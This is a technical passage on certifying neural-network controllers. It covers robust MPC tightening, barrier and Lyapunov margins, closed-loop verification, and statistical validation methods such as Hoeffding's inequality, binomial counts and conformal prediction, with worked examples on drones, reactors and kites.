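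### Predictors for delayed systems

The pipe is a delay, since the controller's action at the inlet reaches the outlet one second later. Delays also occur in plants with a finite-dimensional state. An example is $\dot x(t) = 2x(t) + u(t-D)$, where each command arrives $D$ seconds late. Without a delay, $u = -4x$ stabilises this plant. If $D$ is half a second or more, no controller of the form $u = -Kx$ stabilises it.

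Predictor feedback applies the original rule to the state that the plant will have when the command arrives:

$$P(t) = x(t+D) = e^{2D}x(t) + \int_{t-D}^{t} e^{2(t-s)}\,u(s)\,ds, \qquad u(t) = -4P(t)$$

After the first $D$ seconds, the plant follows $\dot x = -2x$, as if there were no delay. For a nonlinear plant there is usually no such formula, so the controller has to solve the equations of motion over the next $D$ seconds at every moment. A neural operator can replace this calculation. Its inputs are the present state and the commands of the last $D$ seconds, which are a function of time.

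If the network's prediction is wrong by at most $\epsilon$, the plant follows $\dot x = -2x - 4e$ with $|e| \le \epsilon$. The state then settles within $2\epsilon$ of zero but may never reach it, because a network that predicts the state or the command directly can leave a constant error. In the pipe, the network instead supplies a gain that multiplies the state, so the effect of an error in the gain vanishes as the state approaches zero.

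In 2024 Bhan, Peijia Qin, Krstic and Shi proved a result of this kind for nonlinear plants with a known, constant delay, and tested the method on a simulated robot arm with five links. The state ends up in a neighbourhood of the target whose size depends on the network's error. The engineer can make the set of initial states as large as they like, but a larger set makes the operator harder to learn. The proof applies to any predictor that meets a uniform error bound over the relevant states and command histories, so the engineer still has to establish that bound for the trained network.

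When the controller switches on, the command history jumps from zero to the first command, so a theorem that assumes continuous histories does not cover the prediction for the first $D$ seconds. A longer delay also makes the prediction more sensitive to errors in the measured state. Even if the network is exact, an error of 0.01 in $x$ becomes 0.027 in $P$ with a delay of half a second and 0.55 with a delay of two seconds.

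## Using the bound inside the controller

An error bound protects a closed loop only if the controller allows for the error. Control engineers usually treat the error as a disturbance, like a gust of wind, and design the controller to tolerate every disturbance up to a certain size.

### The error as a disturbance

Suppose a network copies a controller $\kappa$ and its output is never wrong by more than $\epsilon$. If changing the input shifts the plant's next state by at most $L_u$ times the change, the loop behaves as

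$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, \kappa(x_k)) + w_k, \qquad \|w_k\| \le L_u\,\epsilon$$

If the network models the plant instead, $w_k$ is simply its one-step error.

Take the unstable plant $x^+ = 1.2x + u$ with the controller $u = -0.7x$, and let the network's error $e$ be at most 0.1. The loop is then $x^+ = 0.5x + e$. A state between −0.2 and 0.2 stays there, because $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2$. This interval is robustly invariant, which means that no allowed disturbance can push the state out of it. From any other starting state,

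$$|x_k| \le 0.5^k\,|x_0| + 0.2$$

This is an example of input-to-state stability. The effect of the starting state fades, and the remaining distance depends only on the size of the disturbance and vanishes if the disturbance does. Here, halving the error reduces the remaining distance from 0.2 to 0.1.

### Constraint tightening

MPC often drives a plant right up to a limit, because that is the cheapest plan. Even a small error can then push the plant over the limit. Robust MPC avoids this by planning with the error-free model but with stricter limits. If one step stretches the distance between two states by at most $L_x$, and other disturbances add up to $\epsilon_\nu$ per step, the real state $n$ steps ahead can differ from the planned one by

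$$r_n = \frac{L_x^n - 1}{L_x - 1}\,(L_u\epsilon + \epsilon_\nu)$$

The controller therefore moves each state limit inwards by $r_n$ for the $n$-th step of the plan, and each input limit by $\epsilon$.

The controller must also find a valid plan at the next step. One candidate is the old plan without its first input, extended by one step of a simple terminal controller. The current disturbance shifts the state $n$ steps into this candidate by at most $L_x^n(L_u\epsilon + \epsilon_\nu)$, which equals $r_{n+1} - r_n$. The old plan left a margin of $r_{n+1}$ to the limits at that moment, so the candidate still has a margin of $r_n$. If the end of the plan satisfies a suitable condition, the same argument applies at every later step, so the set of states with a valid plan is robustly invariant.

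#### The drone

The supplement to the paper by Alsmeier and colleagues applies this method to the 1 kg drone mentioned earlier. Its height may range over 60 m and its vertical speed over 50 m/s. The allowed thrust error is $\epsilon = 3$ newtons, and the plan covers 30 steps of 0.05 seconds. With $L_x = 1.05$, $L_u = 0.05$ and $\epsilon_\nu = 0.001$, the radius at the last tightened step is

$$r_{29} = \frac{1.05^{29} - 1}{0.05}\,(0.15 + 0.001) \approx 9.41$$

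Each range loses this amount at both ends. Alsmeier and colleagues put the loss at 31 per cent of the height range and 37 per cent of the speed range. The horizon cannot be made much longer. The drone should hover at 25 m, and its upper limit is 40 m. With a horizon of 38 steps, the radius exceeds 15 m, so hovering at 25 m would violate the tightened limit.

Much of this loss comes from using one Lipschitz constant for both height and speed, under which every deviation grows by 5 per cent per step. A constant thrust error of 3 newtons actually changes the speed by 0.15 m/s per step. After 29 steps, the drone is off by about 4.4 m/s and 3.1 m. Tightening each range separately by these amounts would shrink the speed range by 18 per cent and the height range by 10 per cent.

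The drone also shows why the condition on the end of the plan needs checking. The plan must end in a terminal set where a cost function $V_T$ is at most 100. A disturbed plan may end slightly outside, in a larger set where $V_T \le \alpha$, and the terminal controller must be able to return from there to the smaller set in one step. The theorem requires

$$L_u\,\epsilon \le \frac{\alpha - 100}{L_v\,L_x^{N-1}}$$

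where $N$ is the number of steps and $L_v$ the Lipschitz constant of $V_T$. At the edge of the terminal set, the published $V_T$ already has a slope of up to 177, so $\alpha$ must be at least 209. But in the model, a drone at rest has the same height one step later, whatever its thrust. This limits $\alpha$ to 144. The published settings therefore do not satisfy the theorem's condition. None of the 100 simulated flights violated a limit, but for this drone the evidence is the simulations and not the proof. A smaller $\epsilon$ or a shorter horizon would make the condition easier to meet.

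#### A smaller error and a larger network

*Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* makes the opposite choice for another system with two states. It allows an error of only 0.00026 in an input that ranges from −2 to 2, so tightening shrinks the allowed ranges by about 0.02 per cent. On a grid with a spacing of 0.01, only 95 starting states no longer had a valid plan. But its network is much larger, with eight hidden layers of up to 512 neurons, compared with three layers of 16 for the drone.

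### Correcting the drift with feedback

The radius of 9.41 assumes that nobody corrects the drift during the 29 steps. Tube control builds a correction into the plan. The controller plans an undisturbed trajectory $z$ with inputs $v$ and applies

$$u = v + K(x - z)$$

so that the real state stays in a tube around $z$. Suppose the correction is 4 newtons for each metre and 4 newtons for each m/s of deviation. Without drag, a thrust error of up to 3 newtons can then move the drone at most 0.75 m and 1.2 m/s from its planned trajectory, however long the horizon is. The correction itself can take up to about 3.9 newtons, because the largest height and speed deviations cannot occur together in the same direction. The planner has to reserve this in addition to the 3 newtons for the network's error. Of the 30 newtons available in each direction, about 23 remain for the plan.

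This works because the drone's equations are almost linear. For a nonlinear plant, the same correction must shrink deviations at every state in the region and for every planned input, which is the contraction property discussed earlier. Alsmeier and colleagues note that adding a feedback controller does not guarantee contraction. The calculation also assumes accurate measurements of $x$ and an exact correction. If a network computes the correction too, $\epsilon$ must cover its error.

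### Settling near the set point or reaching it

In the loop $x^+ = 0.5x + e$ with $|e| \le 0.1$, the state ends up within 0.2 of the set point and may stay 0.2 away forever. Control theorists call this practical asymptotic stability. A constant error bound cannot guarantee convergence to the set point, because it allows a constant nonzero error even there.

With a proportional bound, $|e| \le 0.1|x|$, the same loop satisfies $|x^+| \le 0.6|x|$ and converges to zero. The factor still has to be small enough, because with $|e| \le 0.6|x|$ the state could grow by 10 per cent per step.

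Schimperna and colleagues extended this argument to MPC that plans with a learned model. Let $V(x)$ be the lowest cost that the model predicts over the horizon, with a cost of $\|x\|^2 + \|u\|^2$ per step. If the horizon is long enough, $V$ falls at each step of the model by at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the current step's cost. The real plant ends up in a slightly different state. With a proportional error bound, this difference raises $V$ by at most

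$$C_x\|x\|^2 + C_u\|u\|^2$$

where $C_x$ and $C_u$ shrink with the model error. Both the fall and the rise scale with the square of the distance, so if $C_x$ and $C_u$ are smaller than $\alpha$, $V$ falls at every distance from the set point. A constant model error $\eta$ would instead add terms of order $\eta\|x\|$ and $\eta^2$. Close to the set point these exceed the fall, and convergence stops. For the kernel models discussed earlier, Bold and colleagues had proved only practical stability.

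The theorem also assumes cost controllability, which means that some sequence of inputs brings the real plant to the set point at a total cost of at most $B$ times the lowest possible cost of the current step. If the same $B$ applies to every horizon of two or more steps, the theorem requires a horizon of at least 9 steps for $B = 5$ and 23 for $B = 10$.

A longer horizon also gives the model's error more time to grow. Suppose $B = 10$, the horizon is 30 steps, and both the plant and the model have a Lipschitz constant of 1.1. The estimates in the proof then require a model error on the order of one millionth of the distance to the set point. Schimperna and colleagues describe the theorem as qualitative and its formulas as conservative. The theorem shows that a sufficiently accurate model preserves convergence, but it gives no realistic accuracy target and does not cover limits on the state.

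*Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* switches from the network to a linear rule $u = Kx$ once the state enters the terminal set. The linear rule has no approximation error, so the controller can reach the set point without a proportional bound. With the network alone, the paper's theorem guarantees only that the state ends up in a bounded neighbourhood. The switch can cause a jolt, and the linear rule relies on an accurate plant model near the set point.

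### How much margin the error uses up

Lyapunov and barrier functions make it possible to calculate the effect of an error at each state. For a plant $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, a Lyapunov function $V$ and a barrier function $h$, which is positive at safe states, require

$$\nabla V\cdot(f + gu) \le -W(x), \qquad \nabla h\cdot(f + gu) \ge -a\,h(x)$$

where $W$ is the rate at which $V$ should fall and $a$ is a positive constant. The second condition allows the state to approach the edge of the safe set, where $h = 0$, but not to cross it. A controller error of $\sigma$ changes the left sides by at most $\|g^\top\nabla V\|\,\sigma$ and $\|g^\top\nabla h\|\,\sigma$.

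Mestres, Cortés and Sontag (2025), in *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations*, trained a network to return inputs that satisfy several such inequalities at once. In their simplest example the input is the velocity, so $\dot x = u$, with $V = \frac12\|x\|^2$ and $W = 0.1\|x\|^2$. With a controller error of $\sigma$,

$$\dot V \le -0.1\,\|x\|^2 + \sigma\,\|x\|$$

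so $V$ is certain to fall only where $\|x\|$ exceeds $10\sigma$. An error of 0.01 uses up the whole margin within 0.1 of the target. Their simulations show the same behaviour. The network alone brought the state to a small neighbourhood of the target, and when an optimiser refined the network's output at each step, the state converged to the target.

For a round obstacle with a radius of 1 m, let $h$ be the squared distance from its centre minus 1, and let $a = 1$. At the edge, $\|\nabla h\|$ is 2, so an error of 0.01 m/s can let $h$ fall to about $-0.02$, which puts the state about 1 cm inside the obstacle. To prevent this, the engineer can enlarge the obstacle's radius by that amount or require $\nabla h\cdot u \ge -h + \|\nabla h\|\,\sigma$ during training.

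Mestres and colleagues also describe removing this loss with a final layer that moves the network's output to a control input that satisfies the inequalities. Approximation error then affects performance but not safety or stability. The controller is no longer smooth, but it is still locally Lipschitz. The guarantee also depends on the plant model, because the inequalities still contain $f$ and $g$.

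A model error uses up margin in the same way. Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, certify a network that predicts a plant's next state, with normally distributed noise added. They look for a nonnegative function $B$ that is at most $\eta$ at the starting states and at least 1 at unsafe states, and whose expected value rises by at most $\beta$ per step. The system then stays safe for $N$ steps with probability at least

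$$1 - (\eta + \beta N)$$

With $\eta = 0.01$, $\beta = 0.0001$ and 100 steps, the guarantee is 98 per cent. This figure applies to the network plus noise. If the real plant's next state can differ from the prediction by a further 0.001, and $B$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, $\beta$ rises to 0.0011 and the guarantee falls to 88 per cent.

### Verifying the closed loop directly

A bound on the controller's error treats all errors of the same size alike, although an error that pushes the plant towards its set point does no harm. An engineer who has a plant model can skip the bound and check the Lyapunov condition for the network $\pi$ itself:

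$$V\big(f(x, \pi(x))\big) < V(x) \qquad \text{for all } x \ne 0 \text{ with } V(x) \le c$$

This check needs no reference controller, so it needs no $\epsilon$. If it succeeds and the set $V \le c$ is closed and bounded, that set lies in the region of attraction. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) defines this region as the set of all starting states from which the state converges to the set point. But the certificate applies to only one network, so a retrained network must be verified again, whereas a robust MPC proof covers every network that stays within $\epsilon$ of the reference controller.

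The bound is hardest to use near the set point, where $V$ hardly falls. Suppose $V$ falls by $\|x\|^2$ per step, which is 0.0001 at a distance of 0.01. The error of an interval bound is roughly proportional to the width of the box, so the boxes there can be only about 0.0001 wide. If the error is proportional to the square of the width, boxes about 0.01 wide are enough. With six states, covering the same volume with the narrower boxes takes $100^6$, or a trillion, times as many. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses bounds on higher derivatives for this reason, and notes that interval bounds often become useless on large domains.

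The Lyapunov function's decrease is zero at the set point, so a solver with a numerical tolerance cannot confirm the decrease nearby. According to *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025), earlier methods that left out a small neighbourhood of the set point could not certify convergence. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* adds a second check for this neighbourhood. For a magnetically levitated iron ball, a system with three states, dReal verified the Lyapunov conditions on a region around the desired height. The second check used the linearised loop close to that height. Its eigenvalues all have real parts of −7.48 or less, so small deviations die out.

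*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) verifies Lyapunov functions that are themselves ReLU networks. Such a function is linear on each of many polyhedral regions, and the software lists these regions in parallel and checks every one. It lists them over 150 times as fast as competing tools and has proved stability for systems that the best existing verifiers could not handle. The paper also shows that the verification problem is co-NP-complete. A single state is enough to refute a false claim of stability, but unless NP equals co-NP, some true claims have no short proof.

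Direct verification often still requires an error bound on the plant model. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a Lyapunov benchmark for a drone in a vertical plane, which engineers usually model with six states. The benchmark's designers replaced the drone's equations with a small ReLU network so that the verifier handles only ReLU functions. A proof for the drone itself would also need a bound on that network's error. The benchmark also checks rings of the form $c_1 < V(x) < c_2$. Certifying such a ring shows that $V$ decreases inside it, but not that the state reaches the set point.

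### Faults in published arguments

It is a mistake to rely on a maximum error $\bar e$ that follows only from compactness. If the MPC and the network both return inputs between −2 and 2, compactness gives only $\bar e \le 4$, the width of the whole input range, so tightening by $\bar e$ would leave no allowed inputs. *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* begins with this argument but does not rely on it. It tests the trained network against the limit of 0.00026, and the error stayed within that limit along the trajectories from about 91 per cent of the sampled starting states. The theorems give no guarantee for the other 9 per cent.

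Another mistake is to choose $\epsilon$ after training. Because $\epsilon$ determines how much the MPC tightens its limits, it determines the controller the network should copy. Suppose an engineer designs an MPC for an error of 3 newtons, and the trained network is wrong by up to 3.5. Raising $\epsilon$ to 3.5 produces a different MPC, but the network is still a copy of the old one. The engineer has to solve the new MPC at the sample points, retrain and check again, and nothing guarantees that this process ends. Alsmeier and colleagues avoid this by fixing $\epsilon$ before designing the MPC, and accepting a network only if it meets the limits that follow from that $\epsilon$.

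The state may also leave the region where the bound holds. In the example $x^+ = 0.5x + e$, suppose we have certified $|e| \le 0.1$ only for states between −0.15 and 0.15. From 0.15, the next state can be 0.175, where the error may be larger. If the certified region is the interval from −0.2 to 0.2, the state can never leave it. Even if a Lyapunov function $V$ decreases everywhere in a box, the state can still cross an edge while $V$ decreases. The proof has to start from a set $V \le c$ that fits entirely inside the box.

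For MPC with a learned model, the region must be larger still, because the optimiser also evaluates the model at predicted states that the plant may never visit. Schimperna and colleagues require the error bound to hold beyond the plant's own region by a distance of

$$\eta\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{N-1})$$

where $\eta$ is the uniform bound on the one-step error and $L$ the model's Lipschitz constant. With $\eta = 0.01$, $L = 1.1$ and 30 steps, this distance is 1.6. An engineer who collects data only where the plant is supposed to operate will not have a valid bound there.

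## Validating the error statistically

The closed-loop proofs require a uniform bound on the network's error, which is often unavailable. Computing one for a six-state version of the reactor would take 28 billion MPC solutions, and a Lipschitz constant estimated from data may be too low. Testing can still show how often the error exceeds its tolerance if the tests resemble the network's actual use.

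### Hoeffding's inequality and a learned MPC law

The method comes from *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* by Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018). They trained a network to copy a robust MPC for a simulated tank reactor with two states. The MPC tolerates an input error of 0.0051, on an input that ranges from 0 to 2. To validate the network, they drew starting states at random and let it control the reactor from each one until the state reached the terminal set. A run counted as a success if the network stayed within 0.0051 of the MPC at every step, which guarantees that the run is stable and respects all limits.

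Let $\mu$ be the unknown probability that a random run succeeds, and $\tilde\mu$ the share of successes in $p$ independent runs. Write $I$ for the result of one run, 1 or 0. For any $\lambda > 0$, Markov's inequality gives

$$P(\tilde\mu - \mu \ge \varepsilon) \le e^{-\lambda p\varepsilon}\,\Big(\mathbb E\, e^{\lambda(I-\mu)}\Big)^p$$

The logarithm of this expectation has a second derivative of at most 1/4, the largest variance that a quantity between 0 and 1 can have. The expectation is therefore at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$. Choosing $\lambda = 4\varepsilon$ makes the right side $e^{-2p\varepsilon^2}$, and the same argument in the other direction doubles it:

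$$P(|\tilde\mu - \mu| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2p\varepsilon^2}$$

Hertneck and colleagues ran 34,980 trajectories, of which 99.87 per cent succeeded. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true success rate is at most $\varepsilon = 0.0087$ below the observed rate, at 99 per cent confidence, so a random run succeeds with a probability of at least 99.0 per cent. The whole design, including generating 1.6 million training samples, took about 500 hours on a desktop computer.

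The result almost exactly meets the target of 99 per cent because the procedure adds runs until the bound reaches the target. If the bound never reaches it, the procedure retrains the network and starts again. Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the number of runs is fixed in advance, so each extra check of the results gives the network another chance to pass by luck. Allowing for ten checks would lower the guarantee to 98.8 per cent. The review *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (2023) describes later controllers validated with the same inequality, including one whose designers kept adding training trajectories until it passed.

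### Counting failures exactly

Hoeffding's inequality allows for a variance of 1/4, but an event that happens once in a thousand runs has a variance of only 0.001. The binomial distribution uses this. Suppose $k$ of $N$ independent runs fail. The failure probability is then at most $\epsilon$ with confidence $1-\beta$, if $\epsilon$ is large enough to make so few failures unlikely:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\frac{N!}{j!\,(N-j)!}\;\epsilon^{j}\,(1-\epsilon)^{N-j}\ \le\ \beta$$

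About 45 of the reactor runs failed. If the number of runs is fixed in advance, this formula bounds the failure probability at 0.18 per cent rather than 1 per cent. At the same confidence, 662 runs with at most one failure would have been enough to show a bound of 1 per cent.

Karg, Alamo and Lucia (2019), in *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers*, applied this kind of count to a simulated towing kite. The kite pulls hardest near its minimum height of 100 m. They trained four networks to copy MPCs that plan to stay 0, 2, 4 or 6 m above that limit. For $M$ candidates with up to $s$ failures each, and a chance of at most $\delta$ that an unsafe one passes, a sufficient number of runs is

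$$N \ge \frac{s + L + \sqrt{2sL}}{\epsilon}, \qquad L = \ln(M/\delta)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.02$, $\delta = 10^{-6}$ and three failures allowed, validation requires 1,388 runs of 60 seconds. The required number of runs depends on the number of candidates only through a logarithm, so testing four requires only slightly more runs than testing one.

| Planned margin | Runs that stayed above 100 m | Average pull | Passed |
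|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 660 | 227.5 kN | no |
| 2 m | 1,380 | 226.0 kN | no |
| 4 m | 1,385 | 224.2 kN | yes |
| 6 m | 1,387 | 222.2 kN | yes |

The test counts violations of the height limit, so it covers both the network's error and the errors in the estimated state without requiring a bound on either. But a failure probability of 2 per cent per minute would allow more than one violation an hour on average.

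Alsmeier and colleagues moved away from statistics, replacing the random runs with the coverage bound described earlier. *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator* (2019) reports running a learned MPC on a real robot arm and leaves statistical guarantees for such experiments to future work.

### What zero failures prove

If all $n$ tests succeed, the binomial formula reduces to $(1-p)^n \le 1 - C$, where $p$ is the failure probability to be excluded and $C$ is the confidence. Excluding a failure probability of one in a thousand at 99 per cent confidence takes 4,603 tests. In general, $n$ is about $4.6/p$ at 99 per cent confidence and $3/p$ at 95 per cent. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* gives one failure in a thousand demands as the requirement for the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, so a few thousand realistic test demands could support a claim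 that the software meets it.

For a system that runs continuously, the same rule requires $3/\lambda$ hours without a failure to support a failure rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The aviation figure of one failure per billion hours would take three billion hours, or 342,000 years. A fleet of a thousand aircraft would need 342 years. A single failure would raise the total to 4.7 billion hours.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, conclude from calculations of this kind that no statistical method can establish such rates. They argue that models that extrapolate from a falling number of bugs do not help, and neither does running several separately written programs, because nobody can show that the programs fail independently. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 through Bayesian reasoning.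 If an assessor considers all failure rates equally likely beforehand, then after $T$ hours without failure the probability of surviving another $t$ hours is $T/(T+t)$. A billion hours without failure therefore give only an even chance of surviving a billion more. An assessor who is much more confident than that must have had strong reasons before the test began.

Comparing a network with its MPC takes only computing time. At 20.73 milliseconds per MPC solution, an engineer can test 4.6 million random states in about 26 hours and show that the network exceeds its tolerance at no more than one state in a million. But a controller that acts 20 times a second makes 72,000 decisions an hour, so comparing the two over three billion simulated hours would take 142,000 years of processor time.

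A large test can also miss a small faulty area. The spike constructed earlier for a function of six inputs fills about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ of the input region. A test needs 295 million random samples to have a 99 per cent chance of hitting it at least once.

### Conformal prediction

The methods so far start with a tolerance and estimate how often the network exceeds it, whereas conformal prediction starts with an acceptable failure probability $\delta$ and finds the matching error bound. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys its use in control.

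Suppose the shuttle makes nine test stops that played no part in training. At each stop, engineers subtract the actual deceleration from the predicted one, since only an overestimate is dangerous. Sorted, the nine errors in m/s² are

$$-0.08,\ -0.03,\ 0.01,\ 0.02,\ 0.05,\ 0.07,\ 0.09,\ 0.11,\ 0.16$$

With $K$ errors sorted in increasing order, the bound is the error at position $\lceil (K+1)(1-\delta)\rceil$. For the shuttle's nine errors, $\delta = 0.2$ gives position 8 and a bound of 0.11, while $\delta = 0.1$ gives position 9 and a bound of 0.16, which is below the shuttle's tolerance of 0.23. For $\delta = 0.05$ the formula gives position 10, but there are only nine errors, so the only valid bound is infinite. A finite bound requires $K \ge (1-\delta)/\delta$, which is 19 stops for $\delta = 0.05$ and 999,999 for $\delta = 10^{-6}$.

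If the next stop comes from the same distribution as the nine, all ten errors are equally likely to be the largest. The new error therefore exceeds the other nine with a probability of at most one in ten. This bound holds for any network and any shape of the distribution.

The 90 per cent is an average over all the sets of nine stops that the engineers might have recorded. For the nine they did record, the probability that a new stop's error stays below the largest recorded error may be lower. If errors vary continuously, this probability is below 90 per cent for 39 per cent of such sets and below 80 per cent for 13 per cent of them. To be 99 per cent confident that it is at least 90 per cent, the engineers need 44 stops, again taking the largest error as the bound. This is the same calculation as the zero-failure rule, since $0.9^{44}$ is just under 0.01.

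The probability is also an average over speeds. If one stop in ten starts above 18 m/s, the bound could fail at all of those stops and still be valid. Lindemann and colleagues note that no method can guarantee the probability separately at each input without further assumptions.

#### Surrogates and reachable sets

Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, train a surrogate to predict how far a simulated system will stay from violating its requirement, given parameters such as sensor error. Conformal prediction supplies a margin $d$. If the prediction minus $d$ is positive throughout a region of parameters, a random run from that region meets the requirement with probability at least $1-\delta$. If the result is inconclusive, they split the region and try again. With too few samples the margin becomes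 infinite, so their claim that the method can provide the desired probability with any number of samples is true only in a trivial sense.

Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, tested a network that computes which states are safe for three vehicles that must not collide. The system has nine state variables, too many to solve on a grid. They sampled 3,684,118 states that the network classed as safe, simulated the learned controller from each, and found 731 collisions. This implies, with 90 per cent confidence, that at least 99.979 per cent of the set the network classed as safe is safe under that controller.

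An earlier version of the method could certify only sets with no observed collisions. Allowing some collisions raised the volume of the certified set by 45 per cent, while the guaranteed safe share fell from 99.999 to 99.974 per cent. Both guarantees hold with a confidence of $1 - 10^{-16}$. An engineer could therefore try a thousand candidate sets on the same samples, and the probability that any of the guarantees is wrong would still be at most $10^{-13}$.

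In a harder example, a rocket had to land while avoiding no-go zones, and no set from the original network was 99.99 per cent safe. Lin and Bansal retrained the network on simulated outcomes, with a much smaller penalty for errors on the cautious side, and then certified a sizable set at that level. The percentages refer to states drawn at random from the set, and real vehicles might visit the dangerous states far more often than random sampling would.

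#### The scenario approach

Lin and Bansal also prove that this form of conformal prediction is a special case of the scenario approach, a method for optimisation under uncertainty. An engineer who cannot impose a constraint for every possible situation imposes it for $K$ random ones, and a theorem limits the probability that a new situation violates it. The number of samples grows with the number of quantities being optimised. Li, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Driving Systems Based on Model Learning*, optimise only one, the smallest $\lambda$ that covers a surrogate's error at all the samples. The surrogate predicts how close a self-driving car will come to other road users in a simulated scene. Their formula,

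$$K \ge \frac2\epsilon\left(\ln\frac1\eta + 1\right)$$

gives 1,582 samples for a failure probability of 1 per cent at 99.9 per cent confidence. In one scenario the error bound was 12.0 m, because the car had stopped for no reason in 26 of 3,000 runs. They discarded those runs, retrained the surrogate and obtained 2.7 m. This bound describes a car without the fault. If the 26 runs count as failures, the binomial formula allows a failure probability of no less than about 1.5 per cent.

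#### A bound that updates in flight

*Neural Barriers* uses conformal prediction inside a running controller. A 38-gram drone flies a figure of eight near two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 m/s. The software retrains a model of the wind's effect twice a second, recomputes a conformal bound on that model's error ten times a second, and solves for a safe input a hundred times a second.

*Neural Barriers* gives older errors less weight, with a factor $\rho$ for each step into the past, because flight data break the usual assumption. Successive errors resemble each other, and the wind changes. The total weight of all the data never exceeds $1/(1-\rho)$, and the unknown next error always has weight 1, so no finite bound exists for a failure probability below $1-\rho$, however long the drone has flown. With $\rho = 0.99$, that limit is 1 per cent.

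The general theorem for such weights, which Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues published in 2023, also subtracts a term for how much the distribution has drifted. *Neural Barriers* leaves this term out, so its stated probability is reliable only if the drift is negligible. That probability also applies only to a single moment, not to all the thousands of moments in a flight together.

### Bounds from learning theory

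A generalisation bound uses the training data and needs no separate test set, but it is loose because it must hold for every network that training could have produced. EASA explored such bounds for aviation in two reports with the company Daedalean, in 2020 and 2021, before it wrote its concept paper.

The reactor network of Hertneck and colleagues has 2,757 weights and biases. If its VC-dimension were no larger than that and its 1.6 million training samples were random, EASA's example formula with $\delta = 0.01$ would limit the gap between the error in training and in operation to 11 per cent. The 34,980 test runs gave a limit of 1 per cent, which applies to whole trajectories rather than single states.

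PAC-Bayes bounds are tighter. They apply to a network whose weights someone draws at random from a distribution $Q$ each time it runs. If $P$ is a distribution chosen before seeing the data, then with probability $1-\delta$

$$\mathcal L(Q) \le \widehat{\mathcal L}(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of samples and KL measures how far training has moved $Q$ away from $P$. With a KL of 5,000 and 60,000 samples, the added term is 0.20.

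In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used a sharper form to bound the error of a network that sorts images of handwritten digits into two groups. The bound was about 16 per cent, and the measured error was about 3 per cent. For networks of that size, the VC bound exceeds 100 per cent. María Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues later used part of the data to choose $P$, and their bound on digits came within about one percentage point of the measured error. Using the data this way makes the method resemble a test on held-out data, which is usually simpler and gives a bound at least as tight.

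Even the best of these bounds is far above one failure in a million. The bounds also apply to a network with randomised weights, while a certified controller normally has fixed weights, so an engineer would have to bound the difference in error between the two separately.

### When the tests do not match the operation

All these results assume that tests are drawn independently from the distribution the network will meet in use. Time steps along one trajectory are not independent, because a gust or a poor state estimate affects many steps in a row. The kite's 1,388 runs contain 555,200 control steps, so treating each step as a separate trial would overstate the number of independent trials by a factor of 400. Hertneck and Karg both avoid this by counting a whole run as one trial.

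The controller also determines which states the plant visits. Karg and colleagues trained networks on states drawn uniformly from the kite's feasible region. The mean squared error was 0.0048 on new states drawn the same way, but 0.1642, 34 times as large, on states from trajectories under the original MPC. The remedy is to run the tests with the network controlling the plant, and to repeat them whenever someone changes the network or the plant.

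The density ratio is how many times as likely a state is in operation as in the tests. If it is at most $R$ for every state, the failure probability in operation is at most $R$ times that in the tests. Suppose an engineer tests the pendulum's torque rule at angles drawn uniformly from the full circle and establishes a failure probability of 0.001. If a balancing controller keeps the rod within 1 degree of upright in operation, with all angles in that range equally likely, those angles are 180 times as likely as in the tests, and the failure probability can be as high as 0.18.

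Often nobody knows the ratio. Lindemann and colleagues describe robust conformal methods that assume only a limit on the distance between the two distributions. If the probability of any event can differ by up to 0.01, a failure probability of 0.001 in testing can become 0.011 in operation. To support a claimed failure probability of one in a million this way, an engineer would have to know the operating distribution to within about one part in a million. Other versions adjust the bound after each observed error and need no assumption about the distribution, but they guarantee only the long-run share of failures.

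Karg and colleagues repeated their test with normal, beta and Pareto distributions for the wind and the starting states. The network with the 4 m margin passed each time, with at most three failures. This is good evidence for those distributions, but it does not cover weather that none of them includes.

### Ensembles and other uncertainty scores

Some methods attach an uncertainty score to each prediction. The score can be the disagreement among several networks (an ensemble) or among repeated runs of one network with random parts switched off (dropout). *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) compares both with a Gaussian-process method on surrogates for car aerodynamics, and tests some of the methods on airfoils and car crashes.

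On the cars, all three methods generally gave higher scores where the errors were larger. After rescaling on held-out data, their error intervals covered close to the intended share of new cases of the same kind. The ranking of the methods changed with the dataset and the criterion, so a score that was useful for finding bad predictions was not always useful for setting intervals.

Any of the scores may fail to rise on unfamiliar inputs. Tangsali and colleagues explain that neither dropout nor an ensemble compares an input with the training data. The Gaussian process does, but only after a network has transformed the input, and the transformation may place an unfamiliar shape among familiar ones.

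A score is more useful when combined with conformal prediction. Engineers can divide each held-out error by its score and find the factor that covers, say, 99 per cent of the ratios. The bound is then wide where the score is high and narrow elsewhere. The 99 per cent coverage holds even if the score predicts the error poorly, as long as new cases come from the same distribution as the held-out ones.

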